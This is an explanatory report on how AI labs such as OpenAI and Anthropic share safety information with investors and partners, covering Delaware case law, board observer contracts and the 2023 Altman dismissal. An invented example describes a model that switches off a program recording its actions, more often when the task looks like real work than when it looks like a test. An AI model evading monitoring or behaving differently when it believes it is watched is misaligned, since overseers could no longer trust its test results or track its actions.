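# How safety information passes between AI labs and the companies that invest in them or partner with them

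## Who holds stakes in AI labs, and what counts as safety information

A frontier AI lab (or lab) is a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known labs outside the large technology companies. Both depend on companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which buy shares in them, rent them computing power and sell their models to customers. A company with any of these ties to a lab is its partner.

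A partner that builds a lab's model into its products has to answer to its own customers if the model does harm. The lab may rely on the partner to find out how the model fails in those products, since the lab does not run them. Safety information is anything either of them knows that bears on whether a model may cause harm, such as a test result or an employee's warning. Investment alone does not entitle a company to this information, so a company that owns a seventh of a lab may have no right to read the lab's test reports.

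### Shares, votes and seats

A share is a claim on a company's profits. Most shares also carry a vote, but a company can issue shares without one. Shareholders normally use their votes to elect the directors, who together form the board. The board appoints the chief executive and oversees the managers. Owning shares, even a very large number of them, does not by itself give an investor access to board meetings or board papers.

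An investor who wants to follow the board's work therefore needs someone at its meetings. A designee director is a full voting member of the board whom an investor chose or had the right to choose. A board observer attends meetings and receives board papers under a contract but has no vote. Observers don't have to come from investors. For example, Paul Christiano, a director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, attends the board of OpenAI's commercial company as an observer, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

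Every director, including a designee director chosen by an investor, owes the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf. A designee director owes the company this duty regardless of what the investor wants to know. An observer usually has no such duty and is bound only by the contract. Legal privilege keeps a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. The company can lose that protection by sharing those communications with outsiders, so it has a reason to keep some safety discussions from a partner even when it has nothing to hide.

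Some investors have rights to information even if they have no seat on the board. An information right is a contractual right to receive specified documents or data. A consultation right is a right to be told about a decision, or to give an opinion on it, before the company makes it. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, found consultation rights in some of the contracts they reviewed for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

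OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors' obligation gives them a reason to take safety concerns seriously, but it gives partners no right to learn of those concerns.

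### The stakes in December 2026

Anthropic's owners are easier to trace than OpenAI's because the company had to publish a prospectus before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the prospectus to put the stakes of the two largest partners at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, all in non-voting stock. Both figures are slightly lower if the count includes the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that could in principle raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

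OpenAI has also prepared for a listing, but it announced in June 2026 that it had submitted its registration statement confidentially, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The figures for Microsoft's holding come from Microsoft's own accounts. Microsoft first disclosed a percentage in October 2025, when it reported about 27% "as converted", which counts all the owners' interests as if they were ordinary shares. The figure would have been 32.5% without the funding rounds OpenAI had recently completed, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. Microsoft again reported about 27% for 31 March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). The percentage may have dropped since, because OpenAI has been selling shares to others.

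The OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial company, appoints and removes all of its directors, as Stokel-Walker explains. Microsoft's stake gives it no say over who sits on that board. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three.

| Partner and lab | Size of stake | Votes | Board seat | Observer seat | Supply and sales |
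|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% as converted (31 March 2026) | None in choosing directors | No right to appoint a director | Gave up its seat in July 2024 | OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, plus convertible notes | None on general matters | Shares elect no director | None reported | Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036; Amazon resells Claude |
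| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | None on general matters | None | None reported | Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033; Google resells Claude |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Percentage not reported; committed $5 billion in late 2025 and bought more in November 2026 | None with the November shares | None reported | None reported | Sells Anthropic computing capacity; resells Claude |
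| Nvidia in Anthropic | Percentage not reported; committed $10 billion in late 2025 and bought more in November 2026 | None with the November shares | None reported | None reported | Supplies chips, directly or through other companies |

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports the 2025 commitments by Microsoft and Nvidia, and *anthropic follow the money* cites court filings that show Google has no seat. "None reported" is weaker than "none" because an investor can obtain an observer seat in a private agreement. The published contracts also leave some doubts, since Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, as *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports. The missing passages include chip prices, the revenue targets that unlock Google's funding and the capacity figures that unlock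 Amazon's. US rules let a company leave out terms that it treats as confidential and regards as immaterial to investors, so outsiders have to trust the company about what it removed.

Labs and their partners probably come into contact far more often through supply and resale than through share ownership. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Lichtenberg found in Anthropic's prospectus that sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that these arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. That information is commercially useful to a partner, but it doesn't show how a model behaved in testing.

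The same closeness gives a lab reason to be careful. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Some of them also back its main rival, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that by the end of July Amazon had paid in full and held roughly 5% of OpenAI. If Anthropic warns Amazon of a weakness in Claude, it is warning a company that sells its own competing models and gains when OpenAI does well.

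### Five kinds of safety information

Test results show what a model does under controlled conditions, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request. The lab usually has them first, because it has the model before anyone else. Results such as a failure rate are hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model the testers used, what they asked it, and which safeguards they had switched on.

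Incidents are events in which a model in use caused harm or nearly did. The partner may well learn of an incident before the lab does, since customers complain to the company that sold them the product. Early accounts tend to be incomplete, but a company that waits for a full account before telling the other may leave it exposed.

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has, such as a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The details are dangerous because anyone who learns how to reproduce the weakness can also exploit it. A company may therefore tell its partner that a flaw exists but withhold the details the partner's engineers would need to verify it.

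A breach of procedure occurs when a company skips a step required by its own rules, a contract or the law, such as a pre-release review. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, the breach matters to a partner that relied on the review instead of doing its own. The managers who skipped the step are often the ones who would have to report it.

Staff dissent is the judgement of people inside a company that a model is not ready, or that their managers are ignoring a risk. It may be mistaken or unsupported by measurements. It can also be the earliest sign of trouble, when the only evidence is an experienced tester's unease. A manager can easily treat it as a personnel matter.

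### The steps a concern must pass

Safety information makes a difference at the other company only if someone notices the problem, decides to pass it on, and has a permitted way to do so. The concern must then reach a person who is able to judge it, and that person must act. These steps are the same whether the concern starts at the lab or at the partner.

In an invented example, a lab plans to release a new model in four weeks. Its partner owns non-voting shares, supplies the computing power and will offer the model to its own customers from the first day. The lab's testers give the model the same office tasks in two styles, one neat like an exam and the other untidy like real work. In 1 of 200 exam-style runs and 14 of 200 untidy runs, the model switches off a program that records its actions. In several of the exam-style runs, its written reasoning includes a remark that the task looks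 like a test.

The results suggest, but do not prove, that the model behaves differently when it believes it is being evaluated. The two styles differ in other ways that might explain the gap. If the model does behave differently, the safety tests so far may have made it look safer than it is, and the partner's own tests may have the same defect.

At this point the concern is a test result, but it can lead to other kinds of safety information. If the lab's rules require the testers' manager to report such a finding within a week and the manager does not, there is also a breach of procedure. If testers object in writing to the release date, there is also staff dissent. If a customer's activity records vanish after the release, there is also an incident.

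The testers could notice the gap only because they had results from both styles of test. A partner that received only the exam-style figures would see one failure in 200 and little cause for alarm. The testers must decide whether to raise the matter now or first spend ten days trying to rule out a mundane explanation. Raising it now could delay a product unnecessarily, but waiting would use up more than a third of the time left.

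A lab employee with a safety concern can take it to their manager or the head of safety, but confidentiality agreements normally forbid them from writing to an acquaintance at the partner company. To reach the partner, the concern needs a route that both companies accept, such as a contract clause that requires the lab to report safety results, or a joint committee that reviews models before release. If no such route exists, the employee may be able to go to a regulator.

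Who receives safety information matters as much as the route it takes. The partner's manager for the computing contract may not know whether 14 in 200 is serious. One of the partner's safety engineers could form a view, but would want the transcripts rather than a summary. Directors have a similar difficulty, because they depend on managers for most of what they know. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

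The last step is acting on the information. According to OpenAI's public documents, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board.

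The partner in the example cannot vote to stop the lab. It can still keep the model out of its own products until it has an explanation, if its contract allows the delay and the warning arrives before its customers start using the model.

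## Directors: what a board member may tell an investor

A lab's directors can read test reports that its partners cannot. A director who also works for a partner, or was chosen by one, could pass a warning from those reports directly to that partner. How much the director may share depends mainly on the law of Delaware, where OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated. Disputes there between directors and shareholders go to the Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries.

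Three of the court's decisions, involving a hotel group, a futures exchange and a gene-sequencing company, explain most of the rules. The secrets in those cases were about deals and prices, so applying the decisions to an AI model's test results requires inference.

### What a director is entitled to see

Delaware judges describe a director's right to company information as "essentially unfettered". Directors have this right because they owe the company a fiduciary duty, which they can't fulfill without seeing its records. A company may not give documents to some directors and withhold them from others.

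The right extends to legal advice. The court treats the company and its directors as joint clients of the same lawyers. Joint clients can't keep secrets from each other about their shared matter, so the company can't claim privilege to withhold advice from a director. In a 2020 dispute at the office company WeWork, Chancellor Bouchard ruled that managers can't withhold it on their own authority either.

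In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster applied these rules to a director whose colleagues had deceived him. Jason Kalisman sat on the board of Morgans Hotel Group and had co-founded its largest shareholder, OTK, which owned about 13.9%. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked on a deal that would transfer a Miami hotel and a subsidiary to companies tied to one of them. When Kalisman asked for information, he was told that nothing was being planned. On a Friday the company's lawyer emailed him eleven documents, totaling nearly 400 pages, for a board meeting the next afternoon. The other directors approved the deal at that meeting over his objection.

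Kalisman sued and asked for the lawyers' papers. The company argued that a majority of the board could assert privilege against a fellow director, as courts elsewhere had allowed, but Laster disagreed. He also refused to let the company withhold papers merely because it feared Kalisman would misuse them, since it could sue him if he did. Concrete evidence that he planned to misuse them might have changed the result. Kalisman won access to the legal advice from before that Saturday's board meeting. After that he was openly the company's opponent over the deal, so he had no right to its lawyers' advice about it.

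The court ruled two weeks after Kalisman first requested documents, and he had asked it to expedite the case. That is a long wait if a lab plans to release a model in four weeks. The right to documents was also of little use to Kalisman until he knew there was something to request. A director on a lab's board would have the same problem if managers withheld a bad test result.

### When the investor may hear it

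The duty of loyalty normally requires a director to keep the company's secrets. Delaware makes an allowance for investors who put people on boards in order to watch over their money. Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners v. deSouza*, wrote that the court had no bright-line rule, but he found two situations in which earlier decisions had let a director share confidential information with a shareholder:

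- The shareholder had the right to put the director on the board, under a contract or through its own voting power.
- The director controlled the shareholder or owed it a fiduciary duty, for example as the manager of a fund that owned the shares.

Both descriptions fitted at the futures exchange FairXchange. Two funds run by the venture capital firm Hyde Park owned about 15% of the company and, together with the other preferred shareholders, had a contractual right to choose one of its three directors. They chose Ira Weiss, a Hyde Park partner who also managed the funds. In 2021 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered $330 million for the exchange. Weiss wanted to hire a banker and look at alternatives, and the other two directors began to exclude him from the talks. On 7 December he demanded the documents in writing. The next day a majority of the preferred shareholders, who had been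 working with the other directors, removed him from the board.

After the sale, the funds asked the court to set a fair price for their shares. FairXchange withheld the legal advice it had received while Weiss was a director and told the funds to destroy any they already had. In *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange*, Laster (2023) ordered the company to produce it. He wrote that Weiss "has only one brain" and could not use his knowledge in one job while forgetting it in the other. The company could never have reasonably expected him to keep its secrets from funds he managed.

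The Illumina case had the opposite outcome. Regulators in the United States and Europe had ordered Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, to give up an $8 billion acquisition. Companies controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina and nominated three candidates for its board in 2023. Shareholders elected one, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company. Teno agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing confidential information. He then passed privileged board information to Icahn, whose companies used it to draft a lawsuit against Illumina's directors.

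Fioravanti ruled that Teno had no right to share the information, because Icahn's companies had no contractual right to a board seat and too few shares to elect Teno on their own, and Teno was an ordinary employee with no fiduciary role at the companies that sued. He struck the passages drawn from the information out of the lawsuit. Teno said he had mentioned to another director at a board dinner that he told Icahn "the important stuff", and that the director had not told him to stop, but this did not persuade the judge. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in *Icahn Partners LP v. Francis deSouza* (2024), so the ruling has only a trial court's authority.

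The size of an investor's stake is therefore a poor guide to what the investor may hear. Amazon owns about as much of Anthropic as the Hyde Park funds owned of FairXchange, but it cannot elect directors because its shares are non-voting. If an Amazon employee joined Anthropic's board by some other route, the Illumina decision suggests they could not report back to Amazon without permission.

According to Fioravanti, a director's freedom to share confidential information with an investor does not let the investor tell others. A partner that learned of a flaw this way could not simply warn its customers. Directors can also be liable if they let someone use the information for an improper purpose.

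Having a representative on the board can also create a legal risk for the investor. The D&O Diary's *Calumet and VC Board Designee Risk* (2026) discusses a January 2026 Delaware ruling in a dispute over a litigation-finance venture. It warns that if directors breach their duties, a court may more readily infer that an investor knowingly took part when the investor's representative sat on the board. Some partners may therefore prefer not to have a representative on the board.

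These are Delaware's rules, but both labs have their headquarters in San Francisco. The law firm Allen Matkins, in *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart*, cautions that California may allow fewer people into what Laster called the "circle of confidentiality".

### How a company can cut off the flow

Delaware recognises three ways for a company to keep privileged information from a director, and so from the investor behind that director:

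- It can make a contract in advance, such as a confidentiality agreement with the director or the investor. The courts have not settled how far such a contract can go before it stops directors from doing their job.
- The board can form a special committee without the director. The committee can then hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least while its work continues. The board must do this openly, with the excluded director's knowledge.
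- The company can rely on open conflict between itself and the director. Once the director knows that their interests are opposed on some matter, the director can no longer treat the company's lawyers as their own on that matter.

Secrecy does not count as any of these steps. Morgans could not withhold from Kalisman the legal advice it received while its directors were misleading him, and FairXchange had taken none of the steps while Weiss was on its board. The law firm McCarter & English, in *Corporate Directors and Their Designating Stockholders Are Reaffirmed as Joint Clients*, tells companies they must typically act before the sensitive material exists.

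Privilege covers a lawyer's memo on whether to delay a release, but it usually doesn't cover an engineer's table of failure rates, because nobody wrote the table to obtain legal advice. To keep the table from an investor, a lab would do better to rely on a confidentiality agreement like the one Teno broke.

### A director in the invented example

Suppose the partner in the invented example had negotiated the right to name one of the lab's directors and chosen the head of its cloud business. The lab's board meets a week after the testers notice the gap. In their summary, the managers report one failure in 200 exam-style runs but leave out the untidy runs.

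The director is entitled to the rest, but nothing in the summary would lead her to ask for it. If the board papers include one tester's written objection, she can ask for the results broken down by style of test and will learn of the 14 failures in 200. She can also ask for the transcripts, though she may not be able to interpret them.

Because the partner had a right to appoint her, she may tell it what she has learned. It is less clear what the partner may do with the information. If it postpones its own launch, the lab loses sales and could accuse her of letting its secrets be used against it. She could answer that a distributor's early warning also protects the lab. None of the three Delaware cases settles this question. A cautious director would ask the board for permission to send the results to the partner's safety engineers. Permission would remove the legal doubt, but asking for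 it would give her colleagues a chance to refuse, or to set up a committee without her to deal with the partner.

If the partner had no right to appoint a director, an employee of the partner who joined the board some other way could see the same 14 failures but would need the board's permission to mention them at work.

### Directors with a second loyalty at OpenAI

Reid Hoffman was a director of both OpenAI and its largest partner, Microsoft, for more than three years. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after it bought LinkedIn, which he co-founded. He left the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which then controlled the whole organisation, in March 2023. Microsoft made all three of its early investments in OpenAI while he sat on both boards.

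Hoffman was not a designee director, because Microsoft had no right to put him on OpenAI's board. But he owed Microsoft a fiduciary duty, which looks like the second situation on Fioravanti's list. The match is imperfect because a nonprofit has no shareholders and Microsoft invested in a subsidiary. If OpenAI's testers had found a serious flaw in a model that Microsoft was about to use, his duty to Microsoft would have been a reason to disclose it, but his duty to OpenAI would have been a reason to keep quiet. In an earlier Delaware case that Fioravanti describes, the court thought that a director who also ran a firm that owned half the company would have to tell that firm what he learned, unless his two duties conflicted.

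It is unclear whether Hoffman ever passed a safety concern between the boards. When he left OpenAI's board, he said he wanted to avoid conflicts with the AI companies he and his firm invested in. US competition law also restricts people from serving as directors of two competing companies.

A funder with no financial stake had obtained a seat even earlier, in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, including a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money. Karnofsky could act on a safety concern by raising it with the board, without reporting it to his employer. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded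 Anthropic.

### What Microsoft heard in November 2023

Hoffman's departure left OpenAI's board without a link to Microsoft. Eight months later the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

Some of the fullest evidence about the directors' reasons emerged at a trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His lawyers used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, so the jury heard more about his honesty than about any particular model.

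The directors had come to believe they could not rely on what Altman told them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had written a report on Altman at the request of other board members. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). The board relied partly on the report when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

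Two other directors who voted for the dismissal, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, testified by video. McCauley had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, according to Piedmont Exedra. By 2023 she believed that others in the company were copying Altman's behaviour and that there was "a culture of lying", Lopatto (2026) reported live from the courtroom. Speaking about testing, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, Lopatto reported. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The directors had also found out late about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint safety board's approval.

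Some of this was safety information that a partner could have used. A company that sells a lab's models has good reason to want to know if the lab's directors distrust the chief executive's account of the safety checks.

Microsoft heard almost none of it. The company learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, on Friday 17 November, and the announcement gave no reason beyond the complaint about Altman's candour. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in interviews the following Monday that he still had no fuller explanation. Microsoft had other ties to OpenAI that might have alerted it sooner, but it did not learn of the directors' doubts through them in time. At the trial, Nadella described a right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside OpenAI and a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how Microsoft sold the technology.

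Toner has said that the board gave no warning because the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Their silence afterwards is harder to explain. Later press reports say that they were following legal advice and wanted to protect the executives who had given them evidence. One of those executives was Mira Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. A director acting alone could not properly have passed the evidence to Microsoft, but the board could have authorised a confidential briefing.

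Altman, meanwhile, was talking to people on all sides. Jurors saw a text exchange from those days in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

On the Friday evening Nadella said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati. By Sunday night talks about Altman's return had failed, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds of them said they would go. Five days after the dismissal the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who voted for his return, testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

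### Would an explanation have changed the outcome?

The board may have lost Microsoft's support by saying nothing. Nadella had to choose between a chief executive he knew, who was explaining himself, and four directors who refused to explain themselves. The board already had a written report and could have shown him part of it. His first statement backed the interim chief executive, which suggests that on the Friday he was at least willing to work with the board's choice.

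The other reading is that Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, would have acted to protect its business whatever the board had told it. Nadella testified that his responsibility was to Microsoft's shareholders, that access to the technology was central to the decision to invest, and that he wanted to protect the investment. The report was mainly about Altman's conduct and, as far as the testimony shows, contained no warning that a particular model was about to hurt Microsoft's customers. An account of Altman's dishonesty might have troubled Nadella without persuading him to let OpenAI's staff scatter.

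An explanation on the Friday could have given the board a few more days and perhaps allowed an inquiry while Altman was away. By the Monday, Microsoft faced the possible collapse of its main AI supplier, and probably nothing the directors could have told Nadella would have outweighed that. The witnesses had reasons to present events as they did. Microsoft was a defendant, and looking like an ordinary investor protecting its money helped its case. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats.

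The court did not have to choose between these accounts, because on 18 May 2026 nine jurors found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, CBS News reported. The jury therefore never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders to breach the nonprofit's charitable trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* points out. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

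## Board observers: what they hear and when they can be sent out

Twelve days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its new board. An observer on the old board might have given Microsoft more notice of the dismissal. But an observer's right to attend meetings and read documents comes only from the contract that creates the seat.

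OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish their observer terms. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for US venture capital firms, offers a free model contract for lawyers to adapt, which is a good guide to the usual terms. The October 2025 edition of this contract, the *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (NVCA, 2025), contains an optional clause on observers. On 16 November 2026, NVCA (2026) announced updates to seven of its forms, and its *Model Legal Documents* web page lists this agreement among the latest to change. Investors who signed an earlier version keep the old wording unless the parties amend it.

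### The observer clause, part by part

An investor's right to a board observer lasts as long as the investor owns an agreed minimum number of preferred shares. During that time, the company must invite the observer to all board meetings and provide copies of the notices, minutes and other materials it gives to directors. An optional phrase requires the company to send the copies promptly after the directors get theirs. If the investor's lawyers leave that phrase out, the observer might not see a test report until after the board has discussed it.

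The clause covers board meetings but doesn't mention committees. Michelle Gasaway and Jeremy Winter of the law firm Skadden write that observer contracts typically cover committees too (*The Board Observer*, 2025), so an investor using the NVCA form would need to add them. The omission could matter a good deal at a lab, because if a safety committee examines a model and then gives the board a ten-minute summary, the observer hears only the summary.

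The observer must agree to keep everything confidential. A separate part of the agreement lets the investor use the company's confidential information only "to monitor or make decisions with respect to its investment". That covers almost anything a venture capital fund would want to do, but it is an awkward limit for a partner that sells the lab's model to its own customers. If the observer hears that the model sometimes switches off activity records, the partner may use that information to decide whether to buy more shares, but the wording does not clearly allow the partner to use it to keep the model out of its own products. The partner could argue that a scandal among its customers would also hurt its investment, but it would do better to negotiate broader permitted uses at the start.

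The limit does not apply to information that becomes public or that the investor develops without using the company's secrets. A partner that finds the same fault in its own tests can therefore act on what it found.

The company can withhold any paper from the observer, or send the observer out of all or part of a meeting, on these grounds:

- The observer's access would be reasonably likely to harm the company's legal privilege.
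- It would be reasonably likely to reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information.
- It would be reasonably likely to cause competitive harm or put the company at a competitive disadvantage.
- That part of the meeting relates solely to a subject on which the investor or its representative may have a conflict of interest.
- The investor or its representative is a competitor. This ground is optional.

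The law firm Nixon Peabody notes that the October 2025 edition widened the exceptions for competitive harm and conflicts of interest.

Under the NVCA clause, the company doesn't have to tell the observer that it has withheld something. Some investors negotiate better terms. In one contract in the Law Insider database, the company had to notify the observer of anything it withheld and of any action the board took as a result of the meeting. The company's outside lawyers decided whether privilege was at risk, which made it harder for managers to use privilege as an excuse. Even a notice without details could help a lab's partner, because if it knows the board discussed something its observer could not hear, it can ask questions elsewhere.

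Under the NVCA terms, observer rights end immediately before a company lists its shares. Any investor that had such a right at Anthropic would have lost it in November 2026. Gasaway and Winter say observers are exceedingly rare at public companies, partly because those companies have to publish regular reports anyway.

### Why the exclusions fit a safety incident

Suppose a lab's model has deleted patient records at a hospital that bought it through the lab's partner, and the lab's board meets the next day. The lab's chief lawyer speaks first, about who might sue and which regulators the lab must notify. The observer's presence could jeopardize attorney-client privilege over that advice, so the observer leaves. The head of research then explains how the training went wrong. The explanation includes methods that rivals could copy and a weakness that attackers could exploit, so the lab can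 treat it as a trade secret or as highly confidential information.

Next the directors consider withdrawing the model. The partner sells a competing model and would pick up some of the lost customers, especially if it knew the date in advance, so its observer's presence could plausibly harm the lab competitively. Finally they discuss whether the partner's engineers contributed to the accident by switching off a safeguard, and whether the partner should pay part of the compensation, which gives the partner an obvious conflict of interest. The observer may have missed every item, and the lab may have had a defensible reason for each exclusion.

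The wording still lets the observer object to some exclusions. The conflict ground applies only if that part of the meeting relates "solely" to the conflicted subject, so a discussion of both the fault and the compensation would not qualify. A chair can avoid this problem by making compensation a separate agenda item. The first three grounds require the harm to be reasonably likely, which a court could check. But the investor would first have to find out about the exclusion and sue, probably long after the incident.

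The ground for excluding competitors is much broader, because it doesn't depend on what the board is discussing. NVCA defines a competitor as anyone engaged, directly or indirectly, in the company's line of business. Financial investment firms are exempt if they own less than 20% of any competitor and have no right to name its directors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop AI models, and none is a financial investment firm. A lab that adopted this ground and described its business as developing AI models could exclude their observers from every meeting.

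A partner investing billions of dollars is unlikely to accept that, and the form has a blank for naming investors who never count as competitors. However, NVCA advises caution with strategic investors in its notes to lawyers, meaning companies that invest for business reasons as well as financial return. It suggests considering further limits if one of them gets an observer.

The lab may exclude the observer on these grounds but does not have to. If it thought its partner needed to know about the hospital, it could let the observer hear the engineering account and ask them to leave only for the legal advice. The clause therefore works best between companies that already want to share information, and it gives a partner little protection if the lab would prefer to say nothing.

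### How an outsider's presence can forfeit privilege

Legal privilege is the only ground for sending observers out that a lab has to be careful about even when it is willing to let them stay. If an observer hears legal advice, a court may find that the conversation was not confidential, and someone suing the company can then demand the notes.

Unlike directors, observers are not joint clients of the company's lawyers. Gasaway and Winter conclude that in most circumstances sharing legal advice with an observer would destroy the claim to privilege. If a hospital sued a lab, the hospital's lawyers might then be able to read the lab's legal assessment of which warnings it had missed, because a partner's observer had been in the room. A partner that wanted the lab to survive the lawsuit would also want to avoid this.

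*Board Observers*, from the law firm Stradley Ronon, recommends giving the company an express right to exclude the observer from any discussion with lawyers where the observer's presence might waive privilege. *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the company's right to exclude observers to their lack of a fiduciary duty to the company.

Companies sometimes try to share legal advice without losing privilege by signing a common-interest agreement. In it, two parties with separate lawyers record that they share a legal interest and will keep each other's advice confidential. If a court accepts this, the advice they exchange about that interest stays privileged.

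Courts generally require the shared interest to be a legal one, and signing the agreement does not create it. A wish to launch a product on time is a commercial interest. A lab and a partner could probably meet the test if the hospital were suing them both. They would have more difficulty if they were discussing whether a model is ready to launch and no one had yet been hurt. New York's highest court took a particularly narrow view in *Ambac v. Countrywide* in 2016, limiting the protection to advice about pending or reasonably anticipated lawsuits. Bank of America and Countrywide had exchanged legal advice while preparing to merge, and the court held that a shared interest in completing the merger was not enough.

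Delaware's rule does not require a lawsuit, but it does require the parties to share the advice through their lawyers, as a federal appeals court applying Delaware law explained in the 2007 *Teleglobe* case. Board meetings often fail this condition because the observer is a business executive with no lawyer of their own present. A common-interest agreement is more likely to protect a memo that the lab's lawyers send directly to the partner's lawyers. The agreement can therefore help the companies cooperate after an accident, but it rarely makes it safe to keep an observer in the room while the lab's lawyer gives advice.

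None of this justifies hiding the underlying facts. A careful lab could give the observer an engineer's table of failure rates and withhold the lawyer's memo about it. But managers may find it easier to withhold both, and under the NVCA clause the observer might never know that the table existed.

### What an observer owes the company

The leading decision on the difference between observers and directors concerns Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a holding company that sold traditional Tibetan medicines through a manufacturer it controlled in the Chinese province of Yunnan. The company sold 3 million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its registration statement, the document a company files to describe itself to investors, mentioned a long-term loan but omitted that the manufacturer had defaulted on it and that a court had ordered repayment within 60 days. The company also failed to disclose that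 the Chinese government had frozen the manufacturer's assets. A bank later auctioned the assets, Nasdaq halted trading and the share price collapsed.

Shareholders of Tibet Pharmaceuticals sued defendants including Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs, two board observers chosen by the investment bank that arranged the share sale. They relied on Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes certain people liable for a false or incomplete registration statement even without proof that they meant to deceive anyone. Those people include directors and anyone named in the statement as "performing similar functions". Tibet had warned in its registration statement that the observers might "significantly influence" the board. The trial judge thought a jury could find that they had more influence than a director with a single vote.

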